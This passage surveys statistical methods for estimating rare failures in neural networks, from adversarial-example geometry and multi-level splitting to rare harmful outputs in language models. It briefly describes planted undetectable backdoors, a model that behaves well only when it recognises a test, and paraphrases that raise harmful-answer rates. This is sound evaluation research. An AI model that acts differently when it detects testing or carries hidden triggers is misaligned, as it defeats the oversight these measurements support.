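For a neural network, Franceschi and colleagues assume that the boundary lies between two parallel planes throughout a ball large enough to contain the noise. On 200 ImageNet photographs, their estimate closely matched the noise that the image network VGG-19 tolerated. It also correctly predicted that most images keep their class when their colours are rounded to 3 bits. The fit was worse for noise confined to nearly white pixels, where the measured ratio sometimes exceeded the predicted upper limit, perhaps because white pixels often belong to the background, so the direction of the noise is not independent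 of the direction of the boundary.

### How far from the input random points land

Gaussian noise in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, has an average squared length of dσ². Its length is close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ however large d is. At σ = 0.1, noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 38.8, and nearly every draw falls within 0.2 of that length, so sampling with such noise tests almost no points near the original input. Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, therefore approximate high-dimensional Gaussian noise by a uniform distribution on a sphere of radius σ√d.

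Uniform draws from an ℓ2 ball behave similarly. The inner ball with 99% of the radius holds 0.99^d of the volume, which is 0.04% for d = 784, so almost all draws land in the outermost 1% of the radius.

These points are far from the centre, but in any one fixed direction they have barely moved. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the distance from the centre of a ball of radius ε to a flat cut that separates a share ρ of its volume:

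distance ≈ ε Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With 784 coordinates, a flat cut at 8% of the radius from the center leaves 1% of the ball beyond it, and a cut at 17% leaves one millionth. If the cut is halfway to the surface, the region beyond it is too small for any practical number of random points to hit.

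### Errors under noise as evidence of nearby errors

The same geometry also lets a tester infer nearby errors from distant ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a flat boundary at distance D. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The share v of noisy copies that cross the boundary is therefore Φ(−D/σ), which gives

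D = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − v)

If 1% of noisy copies are errors at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of coordinates, but the length of the noise does, rising from about 0.17 in three dimensions to 5.5 for a small CIFAR-10 photograph and 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image. In the largest case, a 1% error rate implies an error about 170 times closer to the original than the noisy copies are.

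If the boundary is flat, a clean sample also gives a lower bound on D, the boundary's distance from the input. Three million clean draws bound the violation probability at one in a million, which means D is at least 4.75σ. Three billion clean draws raise the bound on D only to 6.0σ, so each further increase takes a much larger sample.

Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary model describes real networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the closest error. Most results for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the formula's predictions. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error of this kind at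 a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could search for any wrong class, it found an error at only 0.024.

If the boundary is not flat, errors under noise do not imply errors near the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right at every point within a distance of 38.96 from a 224 by 224 colour image and wrong everywhere farther away. With noise of σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are errors and a typical noisy copy is only 0.16 from an error, even though the clean image is 38.96 from the nearest one.

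The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality generalizes this last fact. For any set of errors that contains a share v < 1/2 of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σΦ⁻¹(1 − v), and a flat boundary attains this maximum. The inequality holds for any network, but it only bounds distances from noisy images. The five networks that Ford and colleagues compared with the limit were already close to it, so their errors could be moved much farther from noisy images only by reducing the share of noisy copies that are errors.

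A network for handwritten digits was an exception to the link between robustness to small perturbations and robustness to noise. Adversarial training improved the first without reducing the network's errors in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

Random noise can also expose an ineffective defence. Some published defences appeared to resist PGD only because they made the gradient useless. Ford and colleagues found that several of these did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise, which a tester can measure without a gradient.

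### Concentric spheres

The flat-boundary argument concerns noise around one input. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a whole data distribution that is simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network must tell which sphere a point comes from.

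They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. The zero-failure bound puts its error rate on each sphere below about 3 in 10 million at 95% confidence. They then ran a version of PGD that stays on the sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points of the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

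Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem that applies to any classifier. If a share v of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − v) / √d

A cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, is the error set of a given size that lies farthest on average from the other points. In high dimensions most of the sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap with a small share of the surface extends almost to the equator. With d = 500, an error rate of 1% means that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. At an error rate of 3 in 10 million the limit is about 0.22, so the measured 0.18 is close to the best any network with that rate could achieve.

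Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors can be determined from its weights. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly exactly when each of 500 coefficients lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of the coefficients were outside this range. On a typical input, the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel, as random shifts do in the linear example. They estimated its error rate at 10⁻¹¹ or lower, which is too low for a test on random points to distinguish from zero.

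When trained on unlimited new points, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no errors. Violations can therefore be avoided on this data despite its high dimension. The training objective also matters. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and trained it on a limited data set, the average loss kept falling while the worst loss rose, and errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

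### Concentration of measure

The cap argument is one case of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set holds at least half of the total probability, nearly every point lies a short distance from it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this to limit the robustness of any classifier, including one that makes no mistakes on the data. For a sphere of radius 1 the proof goes as follows:

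1. Choose a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The rest of the sphere, where it gives other answers, covers at least half.
2. Add all points within a distance ε of the rest. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, the enlarged set covers at least as much as a half-sphere enlarged by ε.
3. The part left over is at most √(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. Only here can a point be both correctly classified and more than ε from another answer.
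4. If the data for class c are nowhere more than V times as dense as a uniform distribution, the probability that a random point of the class is safe is at most V times this share.

With 784 dimensions, V = 1 and ε = 0.1, at most 1.3% of points are safe. In three dimensions, enlarging a half-sphere by 0.1 increases its share of the surface only from 50% to 55%.

Images fit better in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Here Shafahi and colleagues show that a random point of the class is misclassified or has another answer within an ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

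1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the greatest density of the class. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct from the proof.) If the data fill the cube uniformly, U = 1, and 99.3% of points are within a distance of 1 from another answer or already misclassified. Two random points in the cube are about 11 apart with 784 coordinates and 158 apart with 150,528. The theorem counts every move into another class's territory, even one that alters the image so much that the correct answer changes too.

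The guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ perturbations in the cube. For example, if a classifier splits the cube at the middle of one coordinate, a point far from the middle needs a large shift in that coordinate to change class, no matter how many other coordinates the cube has.

### Where real images depart from the theory

All these limits on the cube depend on U, and real images are far from uniform. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the images of one class are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, which makes U very large. If U grows exponentially with the number of pixels, the lower bound on the probability drops below 0 and gives no information.

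Shafahi and colleagues illustrate the point by replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a b by b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of coordinates by b² but makes the problem no harder. They prove that the unavoidable ℓ2 perturbation grows exactly b-fold, as does the ℓ2 norm of the image. The gap between random and chosen perturbations can still widen. If a classifier averages each block, it cancels much of the independent noise but none of a shift that is equal across the block. The length of random noise needed to change its output, relative to the length of a chosen perturbation that does so, therefore rises b-fold.

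Shafahi and colleagues also compared classifiers on two sets of images with almost the same number of coordinates, enlarged digits (3,136) and CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072). The photograph classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that image complexity matters more than the number of coordinates.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined the density assumption at several resolutions by fitting a box around the images of each class and writing its volume as exp(−λd). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. The theorem is informative only if λ is below about π times the mean squared change per pixel, which for their attacks was around 0.0001 or less. The measured values are thousands of times larger than that limit. The growth in λ is less certain. At the largest size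 they had barely more images than coordinates, and most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals, which can make a fitted box too thin.

Even so, attacks became easier as resolution increased. For a classifier built on the image encoder CLIP, the mean squared change per pixel at which 90% of attacks succeeded fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. Because the larger images have 39 times as many coordinates, the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from about 0.15 to 0.29, although it fell relative to the size of the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or the design of neural networks is the main cause.

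Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice on handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images but lies 6.59 away from an image on average. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the error rate alone does not explain why the errors were so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry that does not rule out robust classifiers for real images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) brings the argument closer to practical architectures, but its networks have random weights.

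### From a grid of samples to a proof

Sampled points can support a worst-case guarantee if one knows how fast the violation score s can change. Rescale a hyper-rectangle so that every side has length 1, and suppose that K is a proven Lipschitz constant, meaning that for all x and x′ in the region

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖∞

If we divide each side into k equal parts and evaluate s at the centre of every cell, no point is more than 1/(2k) from a centre. If M is the largest score found, s is at most M + K/(2k) everywhere, so the property holds throughout the region if this sum is negative.

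If K = 100 and M = −10, then k = 6 is enough, because −10 + 100/12 is below 0. The grid then has 6^d points, which is 7,776 for five sensor readings but about 10⁶¹⁰ for a 784-pixel image.

Arranging the points more cleverly would not make the method practical. A score of −10 rules out violations only within a distance of 0.1, which is a cube with sides of 0.2 and a volume of 0.2^d. If all scores are close to −10, covering the region takes at least 5^d points. With fewer, a narrow spike between the points could rise to 0 without exceeding the permitted slope. Random sampling needs even more points because it leaves gaps that a grid does not. If the region is so small that K/2 is less than the margin at its centre, a single evaluation there proves the property.

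The Lipschitz constant has to be proven, because the steepest slope in a sample may be lower than the steepest slope in the region. Webb and colleagues note that one method for estimating a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example often gives a value larger than the distance to an example already found. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can also plant violations where no efficient test that only queries the network will find them.

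## Measurements: estimating rare violation rates in trained networks and language models

Plain sampling would need about 100 billion draws to estimate a violation rate of one in a billion to within about 10%. Two techniques from rare-event simulation, splitting and importance sampling, can require far fewer. Both concentrate evaluations on inputs where the network comes close to failing, then correct the estimate for this bias.

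### Adaptive multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues adapt splitting, which goes back to a 1951 study of particle transmission, to neural networks. The method replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Take rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 for the violation score s. A violation has to pass every level, so

P(s(X) ≥ 0) = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) × P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) × … × P(s(X) ≥ 0 | s(X) ≥ L_(K−1))

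If the levels are close together, each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The hard part is getting points that already exceed one level, so as to measure how many exceed the next. The algorithm keeps a population of N points and chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N points from the input distribution and compute s at each. Set the running estimate to 1.
2. Choose the level L that a fraction ρ of the points reach. If this level would be above 0, use 0 instead.
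3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of points that score at least L.
4. If the running estimate is now below a chosen cut-off P_min, stop and return 0.
5. If L is 0, stop and return the running estimate.
6. Discard the points below L and refill the population by drawing N times, with replacement, from the survivors. Many of the new points are duplicates.
7. Move each point M times by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which separates the duplicates, and return to step 2.

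A Metropolis-Hastings move proposes a small random step. If the input distribution is uniform and each step is as likely as its reverse, the point moves when the new position lies in the region and scores at least L, and otherwise stays where it is. For other input distributions, the rule also rejects some steps towards less probable inputs. These moves preserve the distribution of inputs that score at least L, so after enough of them each point is nearly an independent draw from that distribution.

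The cut-off P_min lets the algorithm stop when the property holds. If the maximum of s is below 0, the levels approach this maximum but never reach 0, so without the cut-off the algorithm would run forever. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below P_min, the final estimate would also have been below P_min.

Suppose the true rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸ and ρ = 0.1. Seven levels each keep a tenth of the points, and at the eighth, which is 0, three tenths of the points are violations:

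0.1⁷ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁸

Webb and colleagues use N = 10,000 and M = 1,000 in their main test, so one round of moves takes 10 million evaluations of the network, and the seven rounds in the example take 70 million. If the points at every level were independent, the relative variance of the estimate would be about the sum of (1 − P_k)/(N P_k) over the factors P_k, which gives a relative standard deviation of 8%. Plain sampling needs 5.1 billion draws to match that. The same calculation for other rates shows when splitting needs fewer evaluations than plain sampling.

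| Violation rate | Evaluations for splitting | Relative standard deviation | Plain draws for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 million | 5.4% | 1.1 million |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 million | 6.9% | 70 million |
| 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 70 million | 8.1% | 5.1 billion |
| 3 × 10⁻¹² | 110 million | 10.1% | 33 trillion |

With these settings, plain sampling needs fewer evaluations than splitting when violations are more common than a few in a million. Below that rate, each further tenfold drop adds 10 million evaluations for splitting, while plain sampling needs about ten times as many draws.

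### A test against known answers

Webb and colleagues checked the method on a network small enough for formal verification. The network takes six inputs that describe the paths of two cars and predicts whether they collide. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of the benchmark's 500 properties have violations and the other 328 hold.

Splitting found violations of all 172 false properties, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed 8 of them. Finding no violations in that many draws bounds the violation rate at about 3 in 10 billion with 95% confidence, so these eight properties fail only in tiny parts of their regions. Both methods estimated a violation rate of 0 for the 328 properties that hold. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling, though a tester could have stopped plain sampling much earlier for the more common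 violations.

For rates above about 3 in 10 million, the plain samples were large enough to check the estimates, and the two methods agreed closely. In theory, a larger ρ should reduce the variance, but in practice it introduced bias, and 0.1 worked better than 0.25 or 0.5. Changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference.

### Image classifiers

Images have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the moves have to explore all of them. Webb and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on ten handwritten digits and ten small colour photographs, with uniform noise in ℓ∞ balls of various sizes. For the digits, 250 moves per point gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. The photographs, which have about four times as many coordinates, needed more moves for the same accuracy. On a larger network with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes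 per estimate, and its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling, which took about an hour.

The agreement covers only balls large enough for violations to be fairly common. For smaller balls, there is nothing to compare the estimates with. The evidence for these estimates is that they stabilize as M rises and vary little over 30 runs.

In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier during training that minimised a formal bound on the worst loss within ℓ∞ balls of radius up to 0.1. The estimated violation rate at radius 0.2 fell as training went on, but at 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the data. Computing the formal bound at these two radii exhausted the computer's memory, so it could not show these trends. Where both methods ran, the formal method gave a lower limit on the share of images with no violation, since it may fail to prove a true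 property, and splitting gave an upper limit, since it may miss a violation.

Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an explicit and effective adversary. The distance to the closest violation then matters more than how common violations are, and splitting may miss the closest violation if the region around it has probability below P_min.

### What splitting can miss

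Even without an adversary, the estimate has no error bound. Earlier theory shows that splitting is unbiased when s(X) has a continuous distribution and every point is a perfect draw from the inputs above the current level. In practice the points are not perfect draws, because they are produced by a finite number of moves starting from copies of the survivors.

Suppose s has a broad hill that peaks at −5 and, elsewhere, a narrow spike that rises above 0 and fills 10⁻⁸ of the region. The first 10,000 points almost certainly miss the spike, and the survivors gather on the hill. Perfect draws would start landing on the spike once the part of the hill above the current level had become small enough. Short steps never reach the spike, because the rule rejects every step onto the low ground in between. The levels approach −5, the running estimate falls below P_min and the algorithm returns 0, although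 the true rate is 10⁻⁸. Thirty runs would very probably all return 0, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) criticise Webb and colleagues for giving no confidence level, and supply one for a variant called Last Particle. The variant discards only the lowest-scoring point at each level, rather than 90% of the points. It then copies a random survivor, moves the copy t times while keeping its score above the discarded point's, and repeats.

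The advantage is that the progress of the levels then follows a known law. If every replacement is an independent draw from the inputs above the current level, the quantity

−ln P(s(X) > L_m)

after m replacements is a sum of m independent exponential variables, each with mean 1/N. This distribution is the same for every network. A tester can therefore set a critical rate p_c and an error probability α, and choose m so that the sum falls below ln(1/p_c) with probability α. If m replacements pass without a violation, the tester declares the rate to be below p_c. For any network with a rate of p_c or more, this declaration is wrong with probability at most α.

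With N = 2, p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 0.01, the test takes 167 replacements of 40 moves each, or 6,680 evaluations. The zero-failure bound would need 4.6 × 10³⁰ draws to support the same statement. The number of evaluations the test needs grows with ln(1/p_c) instead of 1/p_c.

Part of the saving comes from accepting a rougher estimate. With only two points, each replacement halves the estimated rate, and for a true rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an error of one standard deviation changes the estimate by a factor of about 60. That is accurate enough to decide whether a rate is above or below 10⁻³⁰, but not to measure the rate.

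The rest depends on the assumption of independence. If a spike of volume 10⁻⁸ were at a random place in the region, 6,680 evaluations would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, however an algorithm chose them. A test that only evaluates the network therefore can't give such a strong guarantee from so few points without an assumption about the shape of s. Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution of the levels approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as t grows, under a condition on the proposed steps. But how large t has to be depends on the network, and they use 20 or 40 in their experiments. With N = 2, the replacement also always starts as a copy of the one remaining point.

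Their results on the collision-avoidance networks suggest that the assumption can fail. They compared Last Particle, with p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰, to a complete verifier on 225 network-property pairs.

| | Verifier: property certified | Verifier: not certified | Verifier: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Particle: passed | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Last Particle: failed | 0 | 103 | 4 |

Tit and colleagues count the 9 cases as false positives and attribute them to a p_c that was not low enough. That explanation would require violation rates below 10⁻⁵⁰. In five dimensions, a cube of that volume has sides 10⁻¹⁰ times the region's width, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can usually resolve. It seems at least as likely that the moving points never reached the violations, or that s only touches 0 there without crossing it. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, as they would under any of these explanations.

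On handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a fast formal method certified 22% of images, while 85% passed Last Particle at p_c = 10⁻³⁵. The share of images with no violation lies between these figures. On ResNet50, a standard network, 81% of 100 ImageNet photographs passed at p_c = 10⁻¹⁵ with a radius of 0.02, after about 1,500 evaluations each. Passing is little evidence that a network resists attacks, since PGD would immediately find violations in the linear example with 784 equal weights, where they are far rarer.

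Neither method uses the gradient of s, which takes little computation for a neural network. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) introduces a more efficient estimator that uses this gradient.

### Importance sampling and hybrid methods

Importance sampling draws points from a second distribution q that favours violations, and weights each violation it finds by how much less likely it was under the original distribution p:

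v = average over x drawn from q of 1[s(x) ≥ 0] × p(x)/q(x)

The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every violation that p can. For example, if p is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a flat boundary lies 5.42σ from its centre, the violation rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸. If q is the same noise centred on the nearest violation, half of its draws are violations. About 620 draws from q then give a relative standard deviation of 10%, while plain sampling needs 3.3 billion draws.

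The accuracy of importance sampling depends on q. If q is centred on one violating region and the network has another on the far side of the input, draws will almost never land in the second region. Nearly every run then leaves that region out of the estimate, and an occasional draw with an enormous weight offsets these underestimates in the average over many runs. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling scales poorly with the number of coordinates.

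In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon use adversarial attacks to guide the choice of q. They report accurate estimates on handwritten digits and small photographs, but acknowledge that the method depends on the attacks working and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

PROVERO (Baluta and colleagues, 2021) still uses independent draws to test whether the violation rate is above or below a threshold p_c. According to Tit and colleagues, the number of evaluations is proportional to 1/p_c, so thresholds like 10⁻³⁰ are infeasible. But its confidence level requires no assumption about the network, because the tester controls how the points are drawn. Sampling can also be used inside a formal verifier, as in the method described earlier that replaces each unit's guaranteed interval with one estimated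 from samples.

### What a clean test of prompts leaves open

A language model takes a text, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, picks one, and repeats. The scores are called logits. There is no natural ball around a prompt, so a distribution over prompts replaces the input region. Most systems add a second source of randomness by sampling each token with probabilities computed from the logits, so the same prompt can produce a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one.

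The zero-failure bound still applies if each draw is a prompt together with one output. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 independent prompts and sees no failure. With 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If users then make 10 million requests from the same distribution, a rate at this limit would produce

10,000,000 × 0.0003 = 3,000 failures

The true number of failures may be far lower, but the test is too small to show it. A model that fails once in a million requests has a 99% chance of passing a test of 10,000 requests, and would then fail about ten times in 10 million requests. To be 95% confident that 10 million requests will produce no more than one failure on average, the developer would need 30 million test requests without a failure.

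### Rare outputs over random prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a language model outputs a given target token on random prompts, in a case simple enough to check. The models are small transformers with one, two or four layers. The prompts come from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code, in which every token is independent of the others. The models always pick the token with the highest logit, so only the prompt is random.

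They ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution to estimate the true rates, and kept 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimates are noisy at the low end, where a rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about four occurrences. They then compared two kinds of estimation method, giving each method 65,536 evaluations, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

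The first is importance sampling over prompts. One version samples tokens independently but raises the probability of tokens that increase the target's logit, according to the gradient. Another uses Metropolis-Hastings to replace one token at a time, so it can exploit combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The second kind, activation extrapolation, uses the activations, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. It does not search for a prompt that produces the target. The main version splits each observed activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these for which the target has the highest logit.

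Importance sampling did better overall, and both kinds beat plain sampling. The version that samples tokens independently did better on the smaller models, and the version that walks through prompts did better on the larger ones.

The ranking depends partly on how one scores an estimate of exactly 0, which importance sampling returns whenever it finds no prompt that works. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula is infinite at 0. They avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a tester would not know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the formula with one that stays finite at 0 and repeat the comparison without the adjustment. They find that importance sampling often returns 0 for the rarest tokens, whereas activation extrapolation tends to overestimate.

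Parulekar and Liu also apply splitting to language models. Their score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, as for an image classifier, but they move activations instead of inputs, which avoids searching through discrete prompts. The moves follow a probability distribution that they fit to observed activations, with heavier tails than a Gaussian. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, splitting gives the best results on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, activation extrapolation does best because its errors are mostly overestimates, which may be the better kind of error for a safety audit.

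The method's weak point is the fitted distribution. Even with perfect moves, the method estimates how often the target would be the top output for activations drawn from that distribution, and the fit has the fewest observations in the tail that matters. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their worst underestimates, mainly on prompts of random hexadecimal characters, to a mismatch in the tails.

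Wu and Hilton still think methods that do not search for examples could be useful. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input with a given output, importance sampling would fail completely, but treating the output as random would immediately give the right probability. They also suggest using such methods on a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, by constructing a distribution that gives some probability to every prompt the model could receive in use and showing that the estimated failure rate is negligible.

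There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so a failure rate below the probability of the least likely one would rule out failures altogether. With the vocabulary of 48,262 tokens in these experiments, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ prompts of 30 tokens, so some prompt must have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴⁰ or less, while the experiments only go down to 10⁻⁹.

### Rare outputs for a fixed prompt

Single tokens are also easy to filter out, and the behaviours that worry developers usually take whole sentences. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fixed the prompt and estimated the probability that the model's full answer was harmful. They gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the safety training, and used another model to judge the answers.

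| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one output each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single output in the middle column comes from always choosing the most likely token. Judged only by this output, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would appear equally safe, but they differ by 10 percentage points under repeated sampling.

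Generating ten thousand outputs per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a related distribution in which harmful ones are more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the related one. Their estimates match those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling can't confirm estimates much smaller than this, because 10,000 samples will usually contain no harmful answer if the rate is well below 10⁻⁴. Both methods' estimates are also affected by any mistakes the judge makes.

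Even a precise estimate of the harm rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for its paraphrases. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates do produce harmful answers quickly.

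*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the walk through prompts. It estimates how often a story-writing model with a few million parameters produces text that is very hard to read. The sampler cuts a finished story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours unusual stories. Running the sampler with several strengths of this preference and reweighting the results gives probabilities under the original model. The method does not need a second model that already misbehaves, but it needs many complete generations, which is one reason for choosing such a small model.

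### Forecasts beyond the test set

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combine the two sources of chance. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that an output to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A yes-or-no test loses most of this information, since prompts with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion both normally pass. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability for each of a few hundred test prompts and extrapolate to estimate the highest probability among many thousands of prompts.

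The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts with a score above ψ is close to a straight line in the tail:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and use it to estimate the score that one prompt in n should exceed. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the line puts the top 1% of prompts at 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the top 0.01% is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and for the top 0.001% it is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. In this example, the worst of 1,000 test prompts fails about once in 10,000 outputs, and the method would predict that a deployment with 100,000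 prompts contains one that fails about once in 60.

The forecasts were tested on prompts that a language model wrote to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. Most tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, made using a test set of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In the main comparison of worst-prompt forecasts, which includes test sets as small as 100, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%. Underestimates are the dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

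Small probabilities also add up. If a deployment draws one output for each of n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

and this can be close to 1 even if every pᵢ is tiny. Jones and colleagues found such cases, where no single prompt reliably produced the harmful answer but a large deployment would almost certainly contain one.

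The forecasts extend up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, further than the zero-failure bound allows, because they assume that the tail keeps its shape. They have no confidence limits. If one prompt in 50,000 contained a trigger that made the model fail every time, a test set of 1,000 would probably contain no such prompt, and the ten highest scores would then not reveal the trigger.

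Measuring the elicitation probabilities takes the most computation, and importance sampling reduces the amount needed. Angell and colleagues used their estimates on 30% of the rewritten requests to predict how likely the remaining 70% were to include a prompt above a given probability of harm, and the predictions were close. In both studies, however, the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues leave open what happens when users change their prompts in response to the model.

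## Training experiments: random points and noise compared with worst-case search

Random points take as little computation to use in training as in testing. A training program computes a loss at each point, rather than counting violations, and adjusts the network's weights to lower that loss. How well this works depends on how common violations are, and on whether the loss has a nonzero gradient at points where the property already holds.

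### One training step on random points

Training on random points minimises the average loss over the region,

J(θ) = mean over x drawn from p of ℓ(x; θ)

where ℓ is the loss at one point. Take property 2 of the collision-avoidance networks with its DL2 loss, the product of the margins by which the clear-of-conflict score c exceeds the other four scores. A training step with 128 points works as follows:

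1. For each point and each coordinate i, draw a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and set xᵢ = lᵢ + t(uᵢ − lᵢ). This gives a uniform draw from the hyper-rectangle.
2. Run the network on the 128 points and compute the DL2 loss at each.
3. Average the 128 losses and compute the gradient of this average with respect to the weights θ.
4. Add the gradient of the ordinary data loss, if there is one, and move the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

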